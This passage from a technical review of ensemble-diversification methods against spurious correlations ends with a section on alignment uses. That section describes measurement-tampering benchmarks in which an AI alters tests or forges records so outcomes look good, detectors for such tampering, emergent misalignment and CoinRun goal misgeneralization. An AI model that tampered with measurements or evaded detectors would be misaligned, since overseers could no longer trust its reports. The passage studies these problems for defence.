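The 32 ordinary classifiers started from different random weights, but all used only the MNIST digit. With the gradient penalty, some classifiers learned each of the other pictures. Chance doesn't explain the 61.7% for CIFAR-10, because the best of 96 classifiers guessing at random would score only about 51% on the 10,240 test collages. The classifiers also specialized. In the runs with 32 classifiers, the best one for house numbers scored 79.3% on them and 51.0% on the MNIST digit, so it hardly used the digit.

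On the photographs of cars and trucks, 96 classifiers did better than the 53.4% that DivDis reached with four heads and suitable unlabeled collages, but they are a much larger set of candidates to choose from. Teney and colleagues cannot guarantee that a good classifier will be among them. They also warn that training too few classifiers could leave several features mixed in one classifier, while training too many could split the intended feature among several. In a 2022 addendum, they say they have extended the method to need fewer models.

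The collages suit this method unusually well. Each picture has its own fixed place and the classifiers work directly on the pixels, so classifiers that use different pictures have different gradients. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* that such methods may struggle when two features occupy the same area, as an object's color and shape do. In the DivDis paper's tests, this method learned only the digit in larger collages, where the digit covered four times as many pixels, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC was only 33.4%.

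### Photographs and frozen features

Teney and colleagues also tested the gradient penalty on photographs of six activities. The training photographs show each activity in one kind of place, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs show it in another, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 ordinary classifiers scored 64.9%, and the penalty raised this to 67.1%. But penalizing large outputs, with no comparison between classifiers, gave 67.0%, so the gain is weak evidence that diversity helps.

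In earlier work, LfF scored 63.0% on this dataset even though place and activity go together in the training data, compared with 51.9% for its ordinary baseline. Teney and colleagues got 62.0% from ordinary classifiers on top of a pretrained ResNet-50, so most of LfF's apparent advantage disappears against a stronger baseline.

On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects, the penalty raised the accuracy of the best classifier from 82.9% to 84.2%, averaged over the four styles. In one version of this experiment, the classifier that did best on paintings had an AUC of 79.7% on a separate collection of photographs, compared with 74.6% for the best ordinary classifier, so the improvement was not due only to luck in choosing the best of 64 classifiers.

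For both photograph datasets, the classifiers were small networks on top of a shared, frozen network. Pagliardini and colleagues object, as they did to maximum classifier discrepancy, that classifiers can't recover a feature the shared network has dropped. The objection applies most directly to PACS, where the researchers had first trained the shared network on the source labels. It does not apply to the collages, where the classifiers took the pixels as input.

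Teney and colleagues used labels from the target data to choose the final classifier and, for the activity photographs, to set the strength of the penalty. They set the strength by accuracy on the test set because they found no reliable way to set it without such data.

### Generating the missing combinations

If nobody has photographs of waterbirds on land, a generator might produce some. Scimeca and colleagues use a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. Their method, DiffDiv, works as follows:

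1. Train a diffusion model on the source images, in which all the features match one another.
2. Stop the training early and generate 3,000 images.
3. Train an ensemble to fit the source labels and to disagree on the generated images.

A generator that perfectly reproduced the training distribution would be useless to DiffDiv. It would draw waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, so the mix rate of its images would be zero. DiffDiv therefore depends on a generator that represents bird and background separately and sometimes mismatches them, while still drawing both well enough to recognize.

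Scimeca and colleagues looked for such mistakes on ColorDSprites, a collection of simple colored shapes. They trained a nearly perfect classifier on the full collection, which contains every combination of features, and used it to count the new combinations among the generated images. Early in training, the generator produced many apparent new combinations, but the images didn't look much like the originals. Later it produced realistic shapes and still combined them with new colors. With more training, the new combinations almost disappeared.

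The useful period came at very different times across datasets. The main experiments used generators trained for 100 epochs on the shapes and for 800 and 1,200 epochs on two collections of faces. Someone without examples of the missing combinations can't train the classifier that counts them. The proposed substitute is to choose the generator whose images make the ensemble much more diverse while barely reducing source accuracy. That test has the same loophole as D-BAT. Images from a half-trained generator are probably easy to tell from real ones, so classifiers could disagree on them without learning a new feature or losing source accuracy.

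### Most classifiers kept the shortcut

The experiments used ensembles of 100 ResNet-18s. With ordinary training, all 100 relied on the same feature, which was color for the shapes, ethnicity for the faces in UTKFace and pale skin for those in CelebA. Scimeca and colleagues then trained ensembles with five disagreement losses, including the mutual information from DivDis. They compared using generated images with using real images in which the features were uncorrelated.

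The table gives the percentage of classifiers that no longer relied mainly on the shortcut, first with real images and then with generated ones:

| Disagreement loss | Colored shapes | UTKFace | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, as in DivDis | 14 / 6 | 6 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Cross-entropy between pairs | 1 / 4 | 29 / 6 | 1 / 1 |
| KL divergence between pairs | 9 / 11 | 24 / 6 | 0 / 4 |
| Absolute distance from the average | 9 / 11 | 38 / 23 | 14 / 8 |
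| Squared distance from the average | 16 / 7 | 37 / 17 | 12 / 9 |

The generated images had some effect, even though the generator had never seen an image where the shortcut and the label disagreed. With some of the five losses, they did about as well as real images on the colored shapes, but on UTKFace they did clearly worse with all five. In every case, at least 77 of the 100 classifiers trained with generated images still followed the shortcut.

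The classifiers that gave it up didn't necessarily learn the intended feature. If the UTKFace label had been meant to record age, at most one classifier in 100 would have relied mainly on it. Even this is a weak criterion, because a classifier counted as relying mainly on whichever feature it scored highest on, however low that score was.

Disagreement also lowered accuracy on images like the training data. With the absolute-distance loss and generated images, average accuracy fell from 100% to 78% on the colored shapes and from 86% to 66% on CelebA. Color, shape, size and orientation all match the label in the colored shapes, so a classifier that switched from one to another should have stayed accurate. Many classifiers apparently disagreed by giving wrong answers. Mutual information caused no such drop on CelebA, but it didn't move any classifier away from the shortcut either.

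DiffDiv is supposed to replace real images with uncorrelated features, but Scimeca and colleagues used such images to choose the strength of each disagreement loss. A user who has only the correlated images would have to choose the strength some other way.

A large text-to-image generator could draw a waterbird on land, but whoever writes the prompt already knows which feature is intended and which is spurious. The resulting images also come with labels, so ordinary training could use them directly. Simpler artificial changes don't help much. For example, the blurred copies that Anumasa and colleagues used in 2026 to detect unfamiliar images still show each bird on its usual background.

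### Disagreement on hard training images

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, use no extra images at all. Their method, SED, applies D-BAT's agreement penalty to the training images themselves and gives hard images more weight. If $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on image $n$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss in the batch, the image's weight is

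$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}}.$$

In a batch with an average loss of 0.5, an image with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8, and one with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.4. The average weight in a batch is $1/\bar\ell$, so disagreement matters little at the start of training, when the ensemble's losses are high and don't yet separate hard images from easy ones.

SED also compares only one random pair of classifiers per batch. With five classifiers, this cut the time for one pass through the data from 585 seconds to 53. Rubinstein and colleagues could therefore train on all 1.28 million ImageNet images, although they trained only the last two layers of each network and kept a shared pretrained network fixed.

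On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's categories, the averaged predictions of five SED classifiers were 48.7% accurate. A single ordinary classifier scored 44.7%, the SED paper's version of D-BAT 45.2% and DivDis 41.8%, even though D-BAT and DivDis had unlabeled images from ImageNet-R. SED's advantage comes mainly from averaging. When an oracle picked the best of five classifiers, SED did no better than ordinary classifiers trained with varied settings. The oracle comparison is more relevant under complete correlation, because the aim there is to obtain at least one classifier that uses the intended feature.

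### Hard images that still follow the correlation

Rubinstein and colleagues also tested SED on ordinary Waterbirds, using ensembles of four. The best SED classifier had a worst-group accuracy of about 83%, compared with 76.5% for ordinary training, 78.3% for D-BAT and 87.2% for DivDis. Averaging the four classifiers' predictions gave 80.6% for SED and 78.3% for both D-BAT and DivDis. But 5% of the training images are minority examples. A classifier that follows the background will have a high loss on them, so SED can find these exceptions much as JTT does.

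Under complete correlation, the bird rule and the background rule give the same correct answer on every training image, including the hard ones, so SED penalizes that pair as heavily as two copies of the background rule. This penalty conflicts with the source labels, as D-BAT's does on familiar combinations. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the disagreement term. If one of two classifiers is certain of the correct label for image $n$ and $\lambda\alpha_n$ exceeds 1, the other does best by giving the wrong answer.

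SED could still help by accident, as JTT's error set can. Disagreement about a waterbird on a gray beach might push one classifier toward recognizing the bird, but might equally push that classifier toward recognizing gray beaches.

Rubinstein and colleagues did not test SED under complete correlation, and they say the exact conditions under which it should help still need to be worked out. Their results also show that disagreement on labeled images can become extreme. The SED ensemble that best detected corrupted images had five classifiers that gave five different answers to practically every ordinary ImageNet image, and its accuracy on those images was 1%.

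## Choosing the intended classifier

If diversification succeeds, one classifier recognizes the bird and another recognizes the background, but training doesn't reveal which is which. Both fit the source labels, so testing them on held-out source images can't distinguish them. Their disagreement doesn't help either, because it is the same whichever one is right.

Rejecting the classifier that most resembles an ordinary ERM model works only if ERM learned the spurious attribute, so this rule again depends on the learning-order assumption. It would probably fail on the CelebA task with wavy hair as the label, where ERM seems to have relied on the hair.

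Benoit and colleagues use an oracle to choose the classifier in their tests. To choose without one, a user needs either some target labels or a way to see what each classifier relies on.

### Active and random querying

Lee and colleagues normally choose a DivDis head by *active querying*:

1. For each unlabeled target image $x$, add up the distances between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$.
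2. Ask a person to label the $m$ images with the largest totals.
3. Keep the head that classifies the most of these images correctly.

*Random querying* uses a random sample of target images instead. It wastes labels on images where the heads agree, but the labels can be collected before training and reused if the heads are retrained with other settings.

On MNIST-CIFAR, one actively queried label was enough to find the better of two heads, while random querying needed about 32. Lee and colleagues used 16 actively queried labels on most other datasets.

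### How many labels are enough?

The DivDis paper includes a bound on the number of random labels needed. Suppose there are $N$ heads, and let $\Delta$ be the gap in target accuracy between the best head and the second best. To pick the best head with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels. The proof is short:

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a head's accuracy on $m$ random labels differs from its true accuracy by more than $\Delta/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$.
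2. If every head's measured accuracy is within $\Delta/2$ of the truth, the best head still comes out ahead.
3. The probability that at least one of the $N$ heads is further off is at most $2Ne^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound.

Suppose two heads disagree on half of the target images and one head is always right. The other is wrong on every disputed image, so its accuracy is 50% and the gap is 0.5. With $N = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator is 8.76 and the bound is 36 labels. If we sample only disputed images, one head scores 100% and the other 0%, so the gap is 1 and the bound falls to 9 labels.

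Even 9 is far more than necessary. With two possible labels, exactly one of two disagreeing heads is right about any disputed image. If one head is perfect, it is the one that is right every time, so the first disputed label identifies it. Random labels only have to include one disputed image:

| Labels drawn from | Accuracy gap | Labels by the bound | Labels for a 95% chance of a disputed image |
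|---|---|---|---|
| All images, 5% of them disputed | 0.05 | 3,506 | 59 |
| All images, half of them disputed | 0.5 | 36 | 5 |
| Disputed images only | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The bound is so much higher because it also covers pairs of heads that both make mistakes. Suppose the bird head is right on 80% of the disputed images and the background head on the other 20%. Choosing a head using the label of one random disputed image then gives the wrong head 20% of the time. Using the majority of five labels reduces this to about 6%, and using 16 labels reduces it to less than 1%.

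The bound doesn't strictly apply to active querying, because the most disputed images aren't a random sample. If a head tends to be most confident on a few odd images that it gets wrong, active querying will select those images. This doesn't seem to have happened on MNIST-CIFAR, where the better head was far from perfect but was right about the most disputed images.

Adding candidates requires few extra labels if the gap between the best two stays the same. With a gap of 0.5, the bound rises from 36 labels for two candidates to 67 for 96, the largest number that Teney and colleagues trained. The best two of 96 classifiers will often be nearly equal, which makes the bound very large, but choosing the second best would then do little harm.

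### Four labels against 128

A natural objection is that anyone with labeled exceptions could train on them directly. Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC with 4 to 128 labeled target images. They compared DivDis with two ways of training on the labels:

- ERM on the source data plus the labeled images, all of them minority examples.
- *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which trains a network with ERM and then refits only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced this method.

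DivDis with 4 labels had a higher worst-group accuracy than DFR or ERM with 128. DFR needed far fewer labels than ERM, but even DivDis with random querying needed fewer than DFR. This makes sense because DivDis uses its labels only to choose between two trained classifiers, while DFR has to be fitted on 128 images to select among the roughly 2,000 inputs to the last layer of a ResNet-50.

The labels for ERM and DFR were also more informative in one respect, because someone had to pick images by group. But only DivDis could train on the whole unlabeled target set. ERM was also a weak baseline, because it gives no extra weight to the 128 minority examples, which make up less than 3% of the training data when added to the 4,555 images of Waterbirds-CC. Group DRO with the same 128 images would have been a harder test.

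Lee and colleagues also point out that earlier methods use labeled target data to tune their settings, so DivDis doesn't need a new kind of information. That is a reasonable defense of DivDis when it is compared with JTT, but it doesn't show that choosing a head is the best use of the labels.

With enough labels, training a classifier directly on them should work better than using them to choose a head. Once active querying has found the better head, more labels can't improve it, and on Waterbirds-CC that head had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ordinary network on a version of Waterbirds with no correlation between bird and background, and it reached 91.9%. A user could also choose a head first and then refit it on the same labels.

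### What refitting the last layer can recover

DFR works only if the network has already learned features of the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network can learn these features even when the background always matches the label in training. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds images without any minority examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. A network trained only on birds against gray scored 95.5%. The first network could evidently recognize birds, but gave the background more weight when one was present.

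Pretraining probably explains much of this, so the same authors also trained smaller networks from scratch on images that joined an MNIST 0 or 1, the spurious attribute, to a second picture containing the intended feature. Under complete correlation, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. Refitting the last layer on balanced data made it high when the second picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. DivDis did better than refitting on the car and truck images, presumably because its penalty changes the features themselves and not just their weights.

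A feature can also be present in earlier layers but missing from the last one. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore fits the final classifier to features selected from all layers. This improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### When no classifier is right

Active querying always selects a head, even if all of them are bad, and the queried labels may not reveal the problem. Suppose the four combinations of bird and background are equally common, head 1 follows the background, and head 2 predicts "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. The heads disagree only on landbirds on water, which head 2 classifies correctly, so it would match all 16 queried labels and be chosen. But both heads classify every waterbird on land as a landbird, so the chosen head has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

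DivDis penalizes this pair of heads, but their mutual information is only 0.22, compared with 0.69 for two background heads. Labeling random images would expose the mistake, because a quarter of them would show waterbirds on land. With 16 random images, the chance of missing that group is 1%. So it makes sense to label a few random images after choosing a head, even though active querying needs fewer labels to choose it.

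Another warning sign is a roughly even division of 16 active labels between the heads. This tends to happen when the heads have split the exceptions arbitrarily, because each is then right about half of the disputed images.

Sometimes a classifier outside the candidate set is better than any in it. On the CelebA task with wavy hair, the chosen DivDis head had an average accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 87.0% for ERM. Adding an ERM model to the candidates is a simple precaution. With a gap of 0.5, a third candidate raises the bound from 36 labels to only 39.

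### Looking at what each head uses

A user can choose between heads without target labels by inspecting what each head relies on. Lee and colleagues compared two DivDis heads on MNIST-CIFAR using Grad-CAM heatmaps, which show the most influential image regions. On a randomly chosen source image, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knows that the label is meant to record the vehicle can choose the second head. Heatmaps for six more random images were just as clear.

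They also suggest automating the comparison by using existing outlines or bounding boxes, such as those in ImageNet and COCO (another large image collection). A program could then choose the head whose heatmap overlaps most with the labeled object.

Even when the features occupy separate regions, as they do here, a heatmap shows which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not what it detects there. If the heatmap highlights a bird, the head might be using the shape of the bill, the color of the feathers or the sharp edge where someone pasted the bird onto the photograph. For a chest X-ray, the person would also need to know where a collapsed lung should be visible and whether a drain crosses the same area.

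### SHIFT: removing features by hand

A person who can see what a classifier relies on could also change the classifier directly. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) does this with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). SHIFT starts from a single classifier built on a language model, so it needs neither a diverse set of classifiers nor unlabeled data in which the spurious attribute sometimes fails to match the label.

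SHIFT relies on *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to break a language model's internal activations into parts that people can interpret. An activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ becomes

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}).$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is. Most features are inactive at any given time. $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is what the autoencoder does not capture.

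The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training data would change if each feature were zero, and list the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person examine each listed feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, refit the classifier on the same training data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender always matched profession. The classifier was a single linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

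Step 1 listed 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. To judge each feature, they looked at the words and passages from a large general text collection that activated it most strongly, and at the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. For example, they removed a feature that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, but kept one that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

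| Accuracy on balanced test data (%) | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Keyword method | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then refitting | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matches gender, so 50% is ideal. SHIFT with refitting came within 3 points of the worst-group accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. Refitting used only the original training set, where gender matches profession, but it didn't bring the bias back because the classifier could no longer use the removed features.

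The keyword method, adapted from work on medical images, restricts a classifier to the similarity between a biography and 20 words chosen in advance, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Someone has to know beforehand what the intended feature looks like, whereas SHIFT only requires a person to recognize an irrelevant feature when it comes up.

Marks and colleagues later repeated the test with Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, and judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant. Removing them raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%, and refitting then raised it to 92.9%. The keyword method, which used a list of 20 words, reached 86.7%.

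### Was the test too easy?

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the biographies are too simple a test. Removing only the 10 features at the model's input, which respond to individual words, gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 76.0% from removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 58.5%.

They then skipped the autoencoders and deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr." from the training texts. A classifier trained on the remaining words, using an earlier layer of the same model, had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, the same as SHIFT with refitting. They conclude that the dataset is a poor test and don't claim that SHIFT is a bad method.

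Deleting gendered words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, and SHIFT is supposed to work without that knowledge. But the original experiment didn't really test this, because the researchers who judged the features had built the gender correlation into the data. A better test would use judges who don't know what the spurious attribute is.

The judges would still need features they can understand. In a separate study by Marks and colleagues, people rated the most influential autoencoder features in the biography task at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, and individual neurons from the same model at 36.0. The researchers abandoned a neuron-based version of SHIFT because they couldn't tell which neurons to remove. The raters were machine learning researchers, so other people might find the features harder to understand.

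A person also can't remove a feature that isn't on the list. The autoencoders missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activations, and the ranking in step 1 may miss features too. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) compared two ways of locating features linked to demographic bias in Gemma-2-9B. Ranking features by their effect on the output worked well for race and gender stereotypes about professions, while ranking by correlation worked better for bias about education.

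### Concept ablation fine-tuning

SHIFT removes features from a finished classifier. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes them while a language model is still learning a task. A person first identifies directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, the method removes those directions from the activations. For a single direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one, an activation $\mathbf{h}$ becomes

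$$\mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}.$$

The model therefore has to learn the task without using that concept. The training data stay the same, and the method needs no examples from the target distribution.

One test of concept ablation used *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training examples fit both a model that has only learned to write insecure code and one that has become harmful in general. Concept ablation reduced the harmful answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the training task.

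As with SHIFT, the person has to recognize an unwanted concept from examples of what activates it, which is fairly easy for gender in a biography. The Alignment Forum post describes the later studies, including this one, as promising but still fairly artificial. It calls for tests on concepts that are harder to separate, such as a model doing what a person wants and a model doing what looks good to that person. Passages that activate either concept might look much the same to a human judge.

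## Two tests from AI alignment: tampered measurements and the CoinRun coin

Researchers deliberately made the correlations in the bird and digit images complete. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, a complete correlation can come from the training process, because developers can only reward what they can check. Researchers have tried diversification on two such problems. In one, a classifier has to detect when somebody has falsified the measurements of an outcome. In the other, a program has to learn that the goal of a video game is to collect a coin, although the coin is always in the same place.

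### A diamond and three measurements

A coding model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can also earn the reward by altering the tests. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for studying this problem. The simplest, "Diamond in a Vault", consists of short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" run a few actions that may remove objects, add decoys or change the vault's text description. The program then prints three measurements: the highest shine in the vault, the highest hardness, and a text description of the contents.

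The outcome is good if the diamond is still there. For example, a robber can hide a theft by leaving a rock as hard as a diamond if other actions have already overwritten the code that reports the shine and the description.

The *trusted* programs use only 29 simple action templates, which the researchers chose so that the measurements are never all positive when the diamond is gone. These programs represent cases that people understand well enough to vouch for, such as the actions of an AI system that still imitates human demonstrations. The *untrusted* programs also use 76 harder templates, some of which allow tampering.

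| Share of programs | Trusted, all measurements positive | Trusted, at least one negative | Untrusted, all measurements positive | Untrusted, at least one negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the vault | 50% | 0% | 40% | about 0% |
| Diamond gone | 0% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

On the trusted programs, "the diamond is there" and "all three measurements are positive" are true in the same cases. The first is the intended feature and the second is the spurious attribute. More trusted data can't separate them, because people trust a program only if they are sure its measurements are right. A labeled example where the two differ would be a known case of successful tampering. Roger and colleagues leave such cases out because the label would have to come from a further measurement, such as a person's judgment, which tampering might also fool.

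An untrusted example with positive measurements is called a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if it isn't. AUROC (another name for the AUC used for the chest X-rays) measures how well a detector ranks real positives above fake ones.

The second dataset, "Generated Stories", consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI system with a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and reading the transaction records. In a typical fake positive, the AI system plans to forge the website and the records instead of earning the money.

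### How ACE identifies the intended classifier

With birds, exceptions come in two kinds, and ACE's loss doesn't determine which head will learn the bird. Here the only common exception is positive measurements with a bad outcome, so Daniels and colleagues dropped the half of ACE's disagreement loss that covers the other kind. If 1 stands for a good outcome or positive measurements and 0 for the opposite, ACE then trains the heads to disagree only as (0,1). Head 1 always moves toward "the diamond is gone" and head 2 toward "the measurements are positive", so the user knows before training to keep head 1.

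In a set of 1,000 untrusted Diamond programs, about 100 are fake positives. With a bound of 0.1, ACE selects the 100 programs that its heads give the highest probability of (0,1). If head 1 tracks the diamond and head 2 tracks the measurements, those are the 100 fake positives.

The user can therefore choose a head by assuming a direction of tampering, without needing labels. This assumption doesn't quite hold in the stories, because some include an outsider who tries to make a successful AI system look like a failure. ACE doesn't train its heads to disagree in that direction, but head 1 is still the outcome classifier.

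DivDis's loss can't use the one-sided structure, and its mutual-information penalty suits these data poorly. On the untrusted Diamond programs, the correct pair of heads has a mutual information of 0.42, compared with 0.69 for two heads that both follow the measurements. But if the outcome head also rejected half of the real positives, the mutual information would fall to 0.16. The penalty therefore favors a head that wrongly rejects real positives, though DivDis's third loss term, which controls how often each head predicts each label, may limit this.

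### Results over eight seeds

Daniels and colleagues ran ACE with a bound of 0.1 and DivDis on both datasets, with eight random seeds. They compared both methods with two simple baselines and with the best method from the original benchmark, *probing for evidence of tampering*. This last method trains a linear classifier to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements conflict, for instance when the shine is right but the description is wrong. Such conflicts suggest a failed attempt at tampering. The classifier uses the internal activations of a network trained to predict the measurements. The method then applies the classifier to examples where every measurement is positive, to detect the same signs of tampering.

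Probing did best on both datasets, with an AUROC of 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of probing's score on Diamond, and on the stories it scored lower than probing but well above the baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

Daniels and colleagues cite 0.95 and 0.86 for the original probing results, so their own run of the same method scored 0.10 higher on the stories. They suspect that differences in random initialization and data order caused the gap, and they warn against comparing figures between the two papers. The models may also have differed, since Roger and colleagues used Pythia-1.4B for the stories and the ACE paper names Pythia-1B.

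ACE's result is better than its rank suggests, because its loss treats the untrusted examples as unlabeled, while probing needs their measurements. However, the benchmark's methods start from a network already trained to predict measurements on both the trusted and untrusted examples. If ACE also started from this network, it learned indirectly from the untrusted measurements.

Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful against an AI system capable enough to leave no traces of failed tampering. That is plausible, but both datasets they used contain such traces. The benchmark's other two datasets, about properties of edited texts and the correctness of short programs, lack strong traces and would have been a better test. They would also have been harder, because only about 3% of the untrusted texts and 5% of the untrusted programs in the training sets are fake positives. A lower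 bound of 0.1 would be false for both.

### When all the untrusted examples are harder

Untrusted examples differ from trusted ones in more than tampering. The untrusted Diamond programs use more complicated actions, and only the trusted stories are in simple English. Head 1 could therefore learn to predict "bad outcome" whenever an example looks complicated. It would still fit every trusted label, and it could satisfy ACE's loss by rejecting complicated real positives. A difference in cameras between source and unlabeled images creates the same loophole, but here the difference is part of the problem, because people trust the easy cases for being easy.

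The shift in difficulty can distort the scores in either direction. On the stories, Roger and colleagues found that classifiers fitted only to trusted examples could rank fake positives above real ones more often than not. On Diamond, the shift raised the score. They trained a probe only to distinguish trusted from untrusted positives, without labels for which untrusted ones were fake, and it separated real from fake positives with an AUROC of 0.91. Fake positives evidently looked less like the trusted programs than real positives did. A high score on Diamond is therefore weak evidence that a classifier tracks the diamond.

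Another of their experiments supports this doubt. They replaced Python's keywords and symbols, along with common words from the templates, with random letters. The detection scores hardly changed, which suggests the networks relied mostly on patterns in the generated programs rather than on prior knowledge of Python.

All of these tests also use fixed datasets. An AI system trained to avoid detection might find kinds of tampering that these detectors miss.

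### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to test how well game-playing programs cope with new levels. The player starts at the far left and has to pass obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. In reinforcement learning, a program (the *agent*) tries actions and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. The only reward in CoinRun comes from collecting the coin, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every training level.

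In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally went past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

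An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the coin had some influence on them.

Each level ends at a wall, so an agent rewarded for getting the coin could learn to reach the wall instead, or simply to go right. The agent has two parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall and hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. In a test with a permeable wall, the agent went straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and the critic had learned different spurious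 attributes from the same rewards.

When the coin was in a random place in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level even though its training coins were placed only in the last 20%.

This works less well in some games. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agents learned to go to that corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

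### Aligned AI's claim to have solved CoinRun

Adding moved coins with rewards removes the complete correlation. The harder task is to learn from levels in which the coin has moved but the agent receives no reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, a paper from the startup Aligned AI, claim that ACE solves this problem. Their procedure was:

1. Train an agent on ordinary levels and record which situations earned a reward.
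2. Let it explore 50 levels with moved coins, moving mainly right, and save the images from the first 50 time steps of each.
3. Use ACE to find two reward functions that both fit the ordinary levels but differ on the new images. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end and the other reaching the coin.
4. Show a person a high-scoring image for each function and ask which is correct.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as the reward.

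They also tested a "prudent" agent that skips step 4 and maximizes the average of the two functions. Each agent then played 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.50 |
| Ordinary training | 59.13 |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.42 |
| ACE, reward function chosen by a person | 71.70 |

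The ACE agent got the coin in a larger share of levels than the ordinary agent, by 12.6 percentage points. The paper claims a more than fourfold improvement based on the two agents' margins over the first row, which are 16.20 and 3.63 points respectively. With 50,000 levels, the choice of levels can't explain such a difference, but the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

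The result also lacks two comparisons. The first is an agent trained with real rewards for moved coins, which would show how much better than 71.70% an agent can do. Without that figure, we can't tell how many of the remaining failures come from the wrong goal and how many from lava and monsters. The second is an ordinary agent given another 100,000 steps of practice on the new levels and rewarded for going right, which would show how much the extra practice helped. Practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in one example the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall.

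The prudent agent avoids choosing between the two goals, but this works only if they are compatible. An agent can often pick up a coin on its way to the right, whereas a classifier can't label the same picture as both a waterbird and a landbird.

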